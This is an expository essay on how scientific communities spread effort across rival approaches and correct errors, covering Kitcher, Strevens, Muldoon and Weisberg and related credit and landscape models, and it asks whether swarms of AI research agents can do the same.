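# How scientists divide research among rival approaches and correct each other's errors, and whether populations of AI research agents can do the same

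## Two tasks of a research community: spreading effort and catching mistakes

The division of cognitive labor is how a community's researchers spread themselves over rival approaches to the same question, such as competing theories, methods or research programs. Philosophers of science ask which distribution gives the community its best chance of an answer, and what might lead scientists toward it. A community must also correct its members' mistakes, which scientists do mainly through peer review and replication. Companies and universities now run groups of AI agents, which are copies of a few computer models, on research problems, so both subjects now apply to these agents as well.

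### The chemists of 1787

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, introduced the question of how scientists spread their effort with the example of phlogiston. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry explained it as combination with oxygen. Almost every chemist in Europe favored the phlogiston theory in 1774, but by 1804 chemists had abandoned it. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supported the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an important experiment that reverses the two figures. Once the news spreads, every rational chemist switches to the new chemistry.

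Kitcher invented the date and the numbers, which make the problem easier to see than it would be in the real history, spread over decades. No chemist in the story has made a mistake, since each looked at the evidence and backed the better-supported theory, both before noon and after. Yet in the morning nobody is working on a theory with almost an even chance of being right, and once the news has spread, nobody is working on its rival, which also has almost an even chance. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who directs all the scientists and wants the community to reach the truth in the end. The monarch would consider this a bad use of the workforce. Two hundredths of a degree of support are a weak reason to move everybody at once, and the monarch would prefer some chemists to be slower to see the merits of the case, so that both theories got a longer trial.

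Kitcher grants that nobody can measure support for a theory to two decimal places, but he thinks this changes little. If support comes as a range instead of a number, the community would still sometimes want a minority to stay with a theory whose whole range lies in the lower half of the scale. He also thinks that what is rational for an individual scientist can differ from what is rational for the community even when one theory is well ahead.

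### Scientists who would not change their minds

By the 1790s only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, still hoped to revive phlogiston. Kitcher agrees with the historian Thomas Kuhn that Priestley was probably unreasonable to hold out as long as he did. But Kitcher thinks the community lost nothing by it, because a few stubborn people gave the old theory its last chance.

His second case is continental drift, which Alfred Wegener had proposed. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous demonstrations that the forces needed to move continents would be impossibly large. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the idea anyway, and geologists came to accept moving continents in the 1960s, with the theory of plate tectonics. Contemporaries of Priestley and du Toit could not have known that Priestley's theory would fail and du Toit's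 would succeed, and in both cases keeping the question open took the time of a few people.

Perhaps du Toit was not unreasonable, and geologists of the time could fairly disagree. Kitcher replies that if both positions were reasonable, the community would have done better to split more evenly between them, and we would still have to explain why it didn't.

The dispute over peptic ulcers, which Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) recount in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, shows more clearly how agreement can hold back research. Some doctors blamed excess acid and others blamed bacteria. Early studies seemed to favor acid, an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped. Small groups kept it going until 1984, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence for a bacterial infection.

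People remember du Toit and the ulcer researchers because they were right, but a fair count would also include everyone who spent a career on an idea that came to nothing. These cases show that a minority can matter a great deal, but not how large it should be. Kitcher used a mathematical model to study that question.

### Believing a theory and working on it

The puzzle seems to have an easy solution, because a scientist can pursue a theory, meaning do research to extend or apply it, without believing it. Every chemist could believe Lavoisier after noon while some of them continued with phlogiston experiments. The community needs its members to divide their work among theories, and they can do that even if they all believe the same one.

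Kitcher accepts the distinction but denies that it solves the problem by itself. A rational person presumably believes the better-supported theory because she wants to have true beliefs. As long as she considers only her own beliefs, she should also work on that theory, since working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more false beliefs.

Kitcher distinguishes a scientist's personal aim, to come to hold as many truths as possible herself, from an impersonal aim, for the scientific community to do so in the long run. A scientist moved by the impersonal aim can choose to work on the approach she thinks is weaker because enough people are already working on the stronger one. She then does different work from her colleagues even though she has the same evidence and beliefs.

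Kitcher compares two distributions of scientists among theories. One results when each scientist individually follows the evidence. The other, the community optimum, gives the community its best chance of reaching its goal. In the story of 1787, scientists who each follow the evidence all work on the same theory, which is very likely not the optimum.

An outside observer who wants to know whether a field spreads its effort has to look at what its researchers are working on, because their opinions don't show this reliably. Researchers may be pursuing several approaches even when they all state the same opinion, and laboratories may all be running the same kind of experiment despite much disagreement in the field.

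### Credit and the rule that the first takes all

Few scientists choose their problems purely to add to the community's long-run stock of truths. They also want credit, the recognition a researcher gains for a result, together with the jobs, money and prizes that follow from it. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit for it. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, stresses how harsh this rule is, since it rewards the first discoverer at the expense of everyone else working toward the same goal, however close they were.

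The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of the custom in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Scientists had often quarreled over who was first, most famously Newton and Leibniz over the calculus. Merton doubted that vanity explained this, since some of the contestants were otherwise modest and colleagues with nothing to gain joined in. He argued that science as an institution prizes originality above almost everything, but a published discovery belongs to everybody. Recognition is the only property in it that the discoverer keeps, so he thought scientists defend it as a matter of right.

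Ambition may spread scientists across rival approaches when evidence alone would not. A scientist who wants a prize has a reason to avoid a crowded approach, where she would have many competitors, and to try a less promising one where she has few. Kitcher suggested that communities might owe part of their division of labor to such motives, and Strevens treats the priority rule as a device for allocating resources among research programs. According to *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010), grants, prizes and prestige lead scientists to divide over approaches through coordination that is "neither planned nor explicit".

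The rule has an awkward side. Someone who repeats another person's experiment is second by definition, so priority gives little reward for checking.

### Peer review and replication

In peer review, other specialists judge a piece of work, usually before a journal publishes it or a funder pays for it. Reviewers look for gaps in the argument, missing comparisons and conclusions that go beyond the data, but they rarely run the experiment themselves. Replication means repeating a study, with new data or a fresh implementation, to see whether its result holds. It takes far more work than review, but it can expose faults that don't show in the paper, such as a contaminated sample or a bug in the analysis code.

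Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that every system of publication assumes an author who has already examined the work and answers for it. The reviewer provides a second check. When they set AI agents to work on problems in optimization and physics, they found that one person could produce more results than he could examine. When that happens, the author's own check is missing.

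A second person checking a piece of work catches more errors if they don't tend to miss the same things as the first. Suppose an author overlooks one in five of the errors in her work, and a reviewer also overlooks one in five. If their oversights are unrelated, only one error in twenty-five gets past both. If the reviewer overlooks exactly the errors that the author overlooked, the review catches nothing and one in five still gets through. Real cases lie between these extremes. Errors that different researchers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Human reviewers make them too, for instance when they trained in the same school as the author.

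Kitcher's model leaves out the task of catching mistakes. He assumes that once a method delivers an answer, everybody can recognize whether it is right. That assumption failed in the ulcer case. The 1954 study wrongly counted against the bacterial hypothesis, and researchers who believed the study abandoned a correct approach. An earlier challenge to the study might have kept more of them working on the hypothesis. Instead, the correction had to come from the few who had stayed.

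### Research swarms

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with access to tools, so that it can write code, start an experiment, read the result and go on to the next step. A research swarm is many agents that do research at the same time and can share results. The operator is the company, laboratory or person that runs the swarm and pays for its computing.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a small swarm of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, whose task was to find better ways of training a strong language model with a weaker one as its teacher. Each copy ran code in its own sandbox, a closed-off workspace. All nine could post findings to a shared forum and upload their code to common storage, and a remote server scored each idea they tried. Anthropic gave the copies different and deliberately vague starting points, and otherwise let them choose their experiments.

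*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a project at the chip company NVIDIA, built a fuller shared record. It gave 13 worker accounts a problem in setting up a language model without training data. The workers ran in separate sessions, with no shared conversation or planner. Every contribution they published went into Git, which programmers use to keep every version of their files, with a link to the earlier work it built on. A contribution could be a result, a failed attempt, an untested hypothesis or a verification. In each session, a worker read a summary of the record, picked an earlier contribution, made one change, ran the scoring program and published the outcome. Workers could verify only other accounts' work.

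That last rule resembles peer review, except that one account could confirm another's result while running the same model that produced it. The 13 accounts used three models between them, and each of the eight accounts with surviving logs ran all three at one time or another.

Some swarms are much more organized. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe a deployment of some ten thousand agents in which a few hundred "principal investigators" write proposals, a panel of three AI judges scores them, and the winners get computing time. Asaria and colleagues call this a society and reserve "swarm" for agents that share an environment without any institutions, but it is also a swarm in the wider sense used by Gusev and Bernal Neira, who apply the word to large groups of agents in general. Diversity and verification are two of the society's six design principles,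 and each has its own arrangements.

An operator resembles Kitcher's philosopher-monarch in some ways. It can assign any agent to any approach, and no agent has a career to protect. But Kitcher's monarch could also judge the merits of theories without error, and no operator can do that. Asaria and colleagues raise the same objection to systems in which one supervising agent assigns all the tasks, because the supervisor would have to know in advance which questions will prove productive.

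When several operators work on the same problem, the priority rule also applies among them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The day before, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted proofs for related equations, obtained with the help of AI agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to its coding agent.

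### Two questions about a swarm

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that the benefits of diverse research communities should carry over to AI, since the mechanisms that produce them don't depend on specifically human features. Their argument applies to groups whose members approach a problem differently, and having many agents does not guarantee such differences. The agents in a swarm may share a model, its training data and an operator who wrote all their instructions.

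This could affect how a swarm spreads its effort. Kitcher's chemists moved together because they read the same evidence in the same way, and copies of one model that share a store of results are in nearly the same position. The copies may still behave differently, because a model's output is partly random and each copy may have done different work before. Does a swarm stay spread over rival approaches long enough to test them?

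Shared origins could also affect how well agents catch mistakes. A reviewing agent that runs the same model as the author might miss the same mistakes. It might also catch them, since it comes to the work fresh and may have a test that the author never ran. Do the members of a swarm catch each other's errors?

AI agents might do one of these tasks well and the other badly. They might spread over many approaches but approve one another's false results on all of them, or check each other carefully while all working on the same idea.

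## How competition for credit can spread scientists over rival approaches

Kitcher considers a simpler case, in which chemists choose between two methods for solving one problem. He uses it to work out how widely the chemists of 1787 should have spread over rival approaches, and whether ambition could have led them to do so.

### Two methods for one molecule

Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out bonding patterns, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. They all agree that an individual chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays. Because they are all rational, they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

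A return function gives the probability that a method succeeds, depending on how many people work on it. In Kitcher's simplest version the early workers add most and each later one adds a little less. With n chemists using X-rays, the chance that X-rays succeed is

P₁(n) = p₁(1 − e^(−kn))

The formula for model-building is the same, with p₂ in place of p₁. Here p₁ is the chance that X-rays would succeed with unlimited labor. It is below 1 because the method may be wrong for this molecule, in which case extra people don't help. The constant k measures how quickly adding people raises a method's chance of success.

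Suppose there are N chemists, n on X-rays and the other N − n on models. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can work. He does this to keep the algebra short, since the two chances can then simply be added:

P(n) = p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

Moving a chemist from models to X-rays raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is highest where the gain just equals the loss:

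kp₁e^(−kn) = kp₂e^(−k(N − n))

Dividing by k, taking logarithms and solving for n gives the community optimum:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If the formula gives N or more, everybody should use X-rays. Splitting is therefore best when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. This condition is easier to meet if there are many chemists, if the methods respond quickly to labor, or if the two ceilings are close together.

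By this formula, X-rays should get (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k more people than an even split would give them. This number does not grow with N, so a very large community should divide almost equally, even if one method has a much higher ceiling. In a community that large, the better method already has so many people that adding more would help it very little.

### Twenty chemists and a prize

Suppose there are 20 chemists, with k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.5 for X-rays and p₂ = 0.3 for models. If all of them use X-rays, their chance of finding the structure is 0.5(1 − e^(−2)), or about 0.43. The formula puts the optimum at 12.55 chemists on X-rays, and 13 is very slightly better than 12. With 13 on X-rays and 7 on models, the chances are 0.364 and 0.151, which add up to about 0.51. With the same values, everyone in a group of five should use X-rays, while a group of ten should have two people building models.

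Chemists who only want to be using the method that works will not reach this split, even if they know which method each colleague is using. A chemist who left the other 19 and built models alone would move from a method with a 43 percent chance of success to one with a 3 percent chance.

Now suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that the chemists care only about winning it. Kitcher assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. If n chemists use X-rays, each therefore wins with probability P₁(n)/n. Kitcher compares this to a lottery that may not pay out, in which each ticket is worth less as more people hold one.

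When all 20 chemists work on X-rays, each has a 0.022 chance of winning the prize. If one chemist alone switched to models, her chance would be 0.029, so she switches. Others follow until nobody can gain by moving, which happens with 16 on X-rays and 4 on models. The community's chance of success is then about 0.50. Competition for the prize has produced about four fifths of the improvement a perfect planner could have made.

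It stops short because a chemist compares her own share of each prize, not how much she adds to each method's chance of success. At the optimum of 13 and 7, a model-builder who moves to X-rays raises her chance of the prize from 0.022 to 0.027. But her arrival raises the X-ray group's chance of success by only 0.013, so about half of her 0.027 comes out of her new colleagues' shares. She moves anyway, which leaves the community slightly worse off.

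Kitcher also gives an approximation in which prize-seekers divide in proportion to the ceilings, with p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of them on the better method. It works only when there are enough people to bring both methods close to their ceilings. Here it puts 12.5 chemists on the better method, but 16 actually settle there.

### Methods that need a critical mass

The first few people on a method often achieve very little, so Kitcher also considers an S-shaped return function. A method's chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly once enough people have joined, and levels off at a maximum when a certain fraction of the community is working on it. If that fraction is less than half, both methods can reach their maximums and the community should split. If it is between half and the whole, splitting can still be best as long as the two maximums are close. If it is the whole community, everyone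 should work on the better method.

In this version, prize-seekers can get stuck on one method. Suppose there are 100 chemists, the methods have the same ceilings as before, and each method needs 20 people to reach its ceiling. If everybody uses X-rays, each chemist has a 0.005 chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to model-building alone would have a chance of only 0.002, because one person can barely get it started. Nobody switches, so the community's chance of success stays at 0.5, although 20 people building models would raise it to 0.8. If three chemists switched together, each of them would have a 0.006 chance. Others would then have a better chance by joining them, and the community would settle with 63 chemists using X-rays and 37 building models, enough for both methods to reach their ceilings.

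Kitcher concludes from this that a laboratory director who changes direction and takes her students with her can supply the few people that a neglected method needs. A community with some local autocracy can therefore be more flexible than one in which everybody decides alone.

Kitcher then returns to rival theories, such as phlogiston and Lavoisier's chemistry. Let q₁ be the probability that the favored theory is true and q₂ the probability that its rival is, with q₁ + q₂ = 1. If everybody works on the same theory, the community gains u₁ if that theory is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If scientists split between the two, there is a probability p that both theories get a fair trial and the true one overcomes its present difficulties, in which case the community gains a smaller amount, u₂. The average gain is therefore (q₁ − q₂)u₁ if everybody works on the favored theory and pu₂ if they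 split. With Kitcher's figures for 1787, 0.51 and 0.49, splitting is better unless pu₂ is less than a fiftieth of u₁.

Chemists who wanted to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory would divide in proportion to the theories' probabilities, 51 to 49, provided they were already divided. This result assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its difficulties, an assumption Kitcher himself calls very optimistic.

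### Paying for contributions, for success or for being first

Kitcher's prize is one way of handing out credit, and Strevens compares several in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*. One scheme, which he calls Marge, rewards scientists for their marginal contribution, meaning how much each one raises her program's chance of success. Another rewards every program that reaches its goal, even if a rival reached it first. The priority rule rewards only the first program to do so.

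Which credit scheme is best depends on what a further success is worth. *The credit incentive to be a maverick* (Heesen, 2019) summarizes Strevens's result for problems that are each worth solving whether or not the others are solved. If each extra scientist adds less than the one before, credit in proportion to expected contribution spreads scientists in the way that maximizes total expected benefit. In the example of the 20 chemists, Marge leads to a 13–7 split, which is the optimum.

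But a second team that finds the same structure adds little. Suppose X-rays and models can both work, they succeed or fail independently, and a second success adds nothing. The community's chance of finding the structure is then the sum of the two chances minus their product. The best division moves from 13 and 7 to 14 and 6, because a success by the weaker method is quite likely to duplicate one by the stronger method.

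The priority rule pushes scientists in the same direction. Those on the weaker program know that even if they succeed, a rival with better prospects may succeed first, so some switch to the stronger program. According to *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011), the priority rule puts more people than Marge does on the project with the higher ceiling, which is closer to the optimum. Strevens concludes that the rule is especially well suited to science, where a second discovery of the same thing usually brings little benefit.

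The push can also be much too strong, depending on how the members of a successful program divide their credit. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, quote Strevens as assuming that a program receives a fixed amount of prestige, which its workers share according to their contributions. Workers who contribute equally get equal shares, as in Kitcher's lottery. The table applies equal shares to the 20 chemists, assuming that the methods succeed independently and that a coin toss decides priority if both succeed.

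| X-rays and models | What leads the chemists there | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | Each uses the method more likely to work | 0.432 |
| 19 and 1 | Equal shares of a prize for the first method to succeed | 0.442 |
| 16 and 4 | Equal shares of a prize for every method that succeeds | 0.458 |
| 14 and 6 | A planner chooses the optimum | 0.461 |
| 13 and 7 | Payment for marginal contribution (Marge) | 0.460 |

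Here the priority rule is the worst of the three reward schemes, though it is still better than having no prize. Equal sharing already draws too many chemists to the better method, and the priority rule draws even more. If each chemist instead received credit for how much she raised her method's chance of finishing first, the chemists would split 13 and 7 under the priority rule. These results are for one set of numbers, but they show that Strevens's argument requires both the priority rule and credit within a program that depends on what each person adds.

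Romero (2017) objects to a different premise of the argument, that a first finding would hold up if somebody repeated the work. The priority rule gives scientists little reason to repeat it.

### The cost of coming second

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much scientists lose when a rival beats them. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein used the database's records to find teams that had been racing one another and see who won. The losing teams were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21 percent fewer citations.

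Losing teams are penalized, but they are far from losing everything. In an October 2023 draft, Hill and Stein estimated that losing a race lowered a team's chance of publishing at all by only 2.6 percent, and they concluded that these races are not winner-take-all.

A milder penalty for losing may improve the division of labor. If citations are used to measure credit, a losing team gets about 79 percent as much as the winner. In the example with equal shares and independent methods, using that figure changes the chemists' split from 19 and 1 to 17 and 3 and raises their chance of success from 0.442 to 0.455. This is a rough guide at best, because citations are only part of a scientist's reward.

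The study also does not show whether fear of losing leads scientists to choose a different approach, because Hill and Stein measured what happened to teams after they had raced for the same protein. Their other work gives some reason to expect crowding. In the model in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most entrants, which makes them the most competitive.

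### What scientists know about each other

To choose as Kitcher's chemists do, a scientist has to know the return functions and how many people are working on each approach. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that scientists usually know either. They accept that the race for the structure of DNA, which they take to be Kitcher's motivating case, involved a small enough group for everyone to know what the others were doing, but they don't think most fields are like that.

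They tested this in a simulation, scattering 500 artificial scientists over a square surface, 35 units on a side, whose opposite edges join up. The distance between two scientists represented how hard it was for them to communicate. Both projects had the same maximum chance of success and the same payoff, but the harder one needed more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist counted the colleagues she could see on each project, worked out her marginal contribution to both, and joined the one that offered the greater reward. Everyone made this choice ten times, in random order.

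When the scientists could see the whole community, Muldoon and Weisberg reproduced Strevens's results. As they reduced how far each scientist could see, more scientists chose the easier project. Once the scientists could see no farther than 12 units, a range that covers a little over a third of the surface, most chose the easier project. Muldoon and Weisberg call that a severe misallocation for a community of this size. Below 7 units, or about an eighth of the surface, nobody worked on the harder project.

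The reason is that these scientists behave as if colleagues they cannot see did not exist, so each of them thinks the easier project is short of people and that she would add a lot to it. A real scientist who knew that she could see only an eighth of her field might multiply her count by eight. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that the people near her are a biased sample, because they tend to work on similar problems, and that nobody knows how large the field is. Her estimate would therefore be poor, but it could still be better than counting only her neighbors, so the simulation probably overstates the damage. An operator who keeps a full record of what the agents in a research swarm are doing could avoid the problem.

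Muldoon and Weisberg's objection to known return functions is partly philosophical. They question what it means to say that a research program has a 25 percent chance of success. Phlogiston chemists had no chance of discovering how burning works, while chemists on the right track could succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that any probability between 0 and 1 must express somebody's opinion, and opinions differ. Kitcher had tried to avoid this problem by defining the probabilities relative to what the community currently knows, but scientists who share the same knowledge can still disagree about what it implies for a new line of work.

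In Muldoon and Weisberg's model, disagreement about how easy each project was did much less harm than ignorance of what others were doing. They gave each of the 500 scientists her own belief about how easy each project was. The beliefs were correct on average, with true values of 0.02 and 0.03. When they varied with a standard deviation of 0.01, half the true value for the harder project, 2.5 percent of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. Doubling the spread raised this to 7 percent. The share was larger when the projects differed more in difficulty, reaching nearly 12 percent. In a community of only 50, the smallest spread they tried put about 17 percent on the wrong project, and the error favored the harder project instead of the easier one.

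Muldoon and Weisberg think that if a community already crowds into the easier or more promising project, adding the priority rule would make the crowding worse and might leave nobody on the other project. This is an extrapolation, because their simulations used Marge rather than the priority rule, but the example of the 20 chemists shows how it could happen.

### When a crowd makes the prize bigger

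In Kitcher's lottery the prize has a fixed size, so each additional competitor leaves less for the rest. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argue that this holds only among scientists who share a standard. They define a standard as the shared concepts and procedures that determine which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Two scientists in the same school of thought compete to solve its problems, but both benefit when the school grows, because more people then care about those problems and a solution earns more recognition.

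De Langhe and Greiff compare this to the contest between VHS and Betamax, two incompatible video cassette formats. Each person who buys a machine makes its format more attractive to the next buyer, so an early lead tends to grow even if the leading format is no better. Changing schools also takes time and effort, since a scientist has to learn new techniques and get to know a new community.

In their model, each scientist has a fixed preference between 0 and 1 for each school. She adds a bonus to each preference, equal to the school's share of all the work produced so far multiplied by a number c, and contributes to the school with the highest total. They ran the model with 1,000 scientists and five schools. When c is 0, scientists follow their own tastes and the schools stay about equal in size. As c rises, one school grows larger than the others, and small differences at the start determine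 which one. When c is 1 or more, all the scientists end up in the same school and stay there, because the bonus for a school that everyone belongs to is larger than any preference can be.

If older scientists retire and new ones replace them, a school's dominance can end, as long as c is below 1. In one run with c at 0.75, the leading school reached a little over 40 percent of the community and later lost its lead. When scientists also grow attached to the school they have worked in, complete agreement takes much longer. With c at 1, it took about 66 periods without attachment and roughly 390 to 520 with it. Stubbornness keeps the alternatives alive longer, as du Toit's did for continental drift, but in the model they still die out.

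Large schools attract people in this model because De Langhe and Greiff built that attraction in. The outcome depends almost entirely on the value of c, which nobody has measured for a real science. The model does show that Kitcher's conclusion requires credit per person to fall as an approach becomes more popular. This is plausible for two teams after the same protein structure, but less plausible for a school of thought whose members review, cite and hire one another.

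### Who hears about a discovery

In Strevens's model of the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first automatically gets the credit. Rubin and Schneider point out that no central office assigns credit. Individual scientists credit the person they first hear about, and prestige goes to whoever most of them come to credit. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's famous proof about quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when physicists had become interested in the question, and he got the prestige.

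Rubin and Schneider simulated networks of 100 scientists in which newcomers tend to link to people who already have many links. Two scientists make the same discovery at the same time. The others learn of it one by one, each from the nearest person in the network who already knows, and credit whichever discoverer that person credits. If two thirds of the community credits one discoverer, that discoverer wins the prestige, and otherwise the two tie.

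Well-connected scientists win more often because news of their work travels faster, and older members tend to be better connected. Rubin and Schneider then divided the scientists into two groups of equal ability, one of which had been slow to gain entry to the field. Members of the established group won 42.3 percent of contests against members of the other group, lost 16.7 percent and tied the rest. This advantage disappeared within a few generations if the latecomers eventually made up half of the field, but it could last indefinitely if they made up only a tenth and scientists strongly preferred links with their own group.

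This affects the division of labor because scientists choose the program where they expect credit. Rubin and Schneider set up two programs for which the best division of 100 scientists was 70 and 30, and started the community there. Each new scientist then considered both a program's chance of success and how often members of her group had recently won credit in it. The community quickly drifted away from that division, whether or not scientists preferred their own group.

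In Rubin and Schneider's model, the drift only slightly lowers the community's chance of making the discovery. With the return functions they chose, that chance is 92.2 percent at the optimal division of the 100 scientists, 91.7 percent when they are split 90–10 or 50–50, and 90.9 percent when all of them work on the better program. The model gives good reason to think that the priority rule can treat people unfairly, but much weaker reason to think that the unfairness prevents many discoveries, at least when either program has a good chance of succeeding with the people it has.

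The same is true of the 20 chemists, who lose less than two percentage points by settling at 16 and 4 instead of 13 and 7. A community can be well off the optimum without much harm. The harm is serious when it abandons an approach that had a substantial chance of being the only one to work, as with the 100 chemists who could not get model-building started.

### Bold and cautious researchers

Scientists also differ in how they work, with some pursuing risky projects that could transform a field and others making small, reliable advances. Philosophers who model research as the exploration of unknown terrain have argued that a community needs a mixture of the two. Heesen argues that credit probably can't produce the right mixture.

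In Heesen's model, a scientist planning a project weighs its chance of success (p), its impact if it succeeds (c) and the speed at which she can complete such projects. Improving one of these makes at least one of the others worse, so her speed depends on the p and c she chooses. If credit is proportional to impact, her expected credit per unit of time is p times c times speed. Heesen proves that, under fairly general conditions, exactly one combination maximizes this rate. The best combination depends on her abilities, which determine how much speed or chance of success she must give up for more impact.

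Heesen gives an example with two scientists whose abilities mirror each other. One does best with a success chance of 0.52 and an impact of 0.38, the other with a success chance of 0.38 and an impact of 0.52. A community's mix of bold and cautious researchers will therefore reflect its members' abilities, and there is no reason for that to be the mix the community needs. Heesen cites evidence that such abilities are fairly stable. Scientists' average productivity stays roughly constant over their careers, and their most influential papers come at random points.

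A funder could reward impact more heavily. If credit grows with the square of impact, the cautious scientist's boldness rises from 0.38 to 0.53 and the bold scientist's from 0.52 to 0.64, so the first is still the more cautious. Heesen concludes that if 30 percent of a community have the bolder kind of ability and the optimum calls for 60 percent, changing the rewards won't raise the share to 60 percent. The change would also disturb the division of labor over problems, since Strevens's argument depends on credit being proportional to impact.

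This is less discouraging if a community only wants more risky work. After the change, the cautious scientist takes on projects about as ambitious as those the bold one chose before. But the extra reward cannot make two scientists with the same abilities choose differently, because in Heesen's model a scientist's expected credit does not depend on what anyone else is doing. In Kitcher's model, identical chemists end up on different methods because each one who joins a method makes it less rewarding for the next.

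## How researchers search a field whose best approaches are unknown

The chemists in Kitcher's example know that they can use X-rays or build models, and how likely each method is to succeed. The other models of credit also begin with a list of projects, which Muldoon and Weisberg count among the models' idealizations. In many fields, nobody could write such a list. Scientists find out which approaches exist, and how good they are, by trying some and reading about others.

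De Langhe (2014), in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor*, objects that creating a new theory takes labor too, which scientists could have spent on existing theories. In his model they can start a new one at any time. If A scientists currently work on a theory and scientists have made P contributions to it so far, the expected value of one more contribution is

(A + 1)^α / (P + 1)

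A popular theory is more rewarding to work on because its supporters can specialize, and α measures the strength of this effect. But each contribution leaves less to discover within that theory. A theory that nobody has worked on has a value of 1, so scientists become more likely to start new theories as contributions to the old ones accumulate, and theories rise and fall in cycles. The model cannot show how scientists find good theories, because no theory in this formula is better than any other.

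### A landscape of approaches

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) presents a model designed for this problem. Weisberg and Muldoon accept that the credit models suit a race for one definite answer, such as the structure of DNA, but they think most research is more like the work on artificial DNA in the 2000s. One group of chemists made new DNA bases, another built them into a strand, and a third studied their properties by computer. Each discovery gave other groups something to work on next.

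An epistemic landscape is a map of one research topic. Each location is an approach, which Weisberg and Muldoon define as a combination of a question, instruments and techniques, methods of analysis and background theories. Similar approaches are close together, and the height of a location is the significance of the truths that scientists would find with that approach.

Their map is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, or 10,201 approaches, whose opposite edges join up. Two smooth hills cover about a fifth of it, and everywhere else the height is zero. Scientists start at random places on the flat ground and cannot see where the hills are. Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for moving about:

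- Followers build on approaches that somebody has already tried. A follower looks at the eight squares around her and moves to a visited one if it is higher than her own. If none is higher, she tries an unvisited square, and if there are no unvisited squares either, she stops.
- Mavericks avoid approaches that somebody has already tried. As long as her present square is at least as high as her last one, a maverick moves to an unvisited neighbor. If there is none, she moves to a higher neighbor or stops. If her present square is lower than her last one, she steps back and picks a new direction at random.
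- Controls ignore everyone else. A control keeps going while the ground rises, turns back when it falls, and occasionally changes direction on level ground.

Ten controls found both summits in 95 of 100 runs, but half of those runs took more than 2,500 turns. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers did so in only 12 percent of runs. Ten mavericks found both in 99 percent of runs, after an average of 80 turns. A group of 400 mavericks visited 90 percent of the squares on the hills within 200 turns, while 400 followers had visited only 17 percent after 1,000 turns.

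Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed the two types. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills explored from 17 to 28 percent, and adding 10 to 100 followers raised it from 7 to 15 percent. Because the larger group gained more, they concluded that mavericks also help followers by leaving trails to better ground. They recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks. This recommendation assumes that mavericks cost more because they cannot borrow their colleagues' techniques and equipment. Without that assumption, their results favor a community of only mavericks.

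### The mistakes in the program

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original code and found mistakes in two of the three rules. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98 percent of the time. The program also sent followers to visited squares that were only as high as their own. A lone follower on flat ground would step onto a new square, then back onto the previous one, and repeat this forever.

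Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and reran the simulations. The table gives the share of runs in which ten scientists found both summits, and the share of the hills that larger groups had explored after 200 steps.

| Rule | Both summits found by 10 scientists | Hills explored by 100 scientists | Hills explored by 200 scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 79% | 23% | 29% |
| Mavericks | 75% | 37% | 51% |
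| Controls | 100% | 67% | 84% |

The controls, who ignore everyone else, now do best. On flat ground they mostly walk in straight lines, which covers unknown territory well. Mavericks still explore more than followers, so Weisberg and Muldoon were right that copying can waste effort. But their mavericks had such a large advantage largely because the other scientists could hardly move.

The claim that mavericks help followers has less support. Alexander and colleagues counted the squares each type explored. On their own, 100 followers explored 23 percent of the hills, compared with 21 percent when 50 mavericks joined them, so the whole improvement came from the mavericks' own work. In the original simulation, mavericks had freed followers who got stuck only because of the programming mistake.

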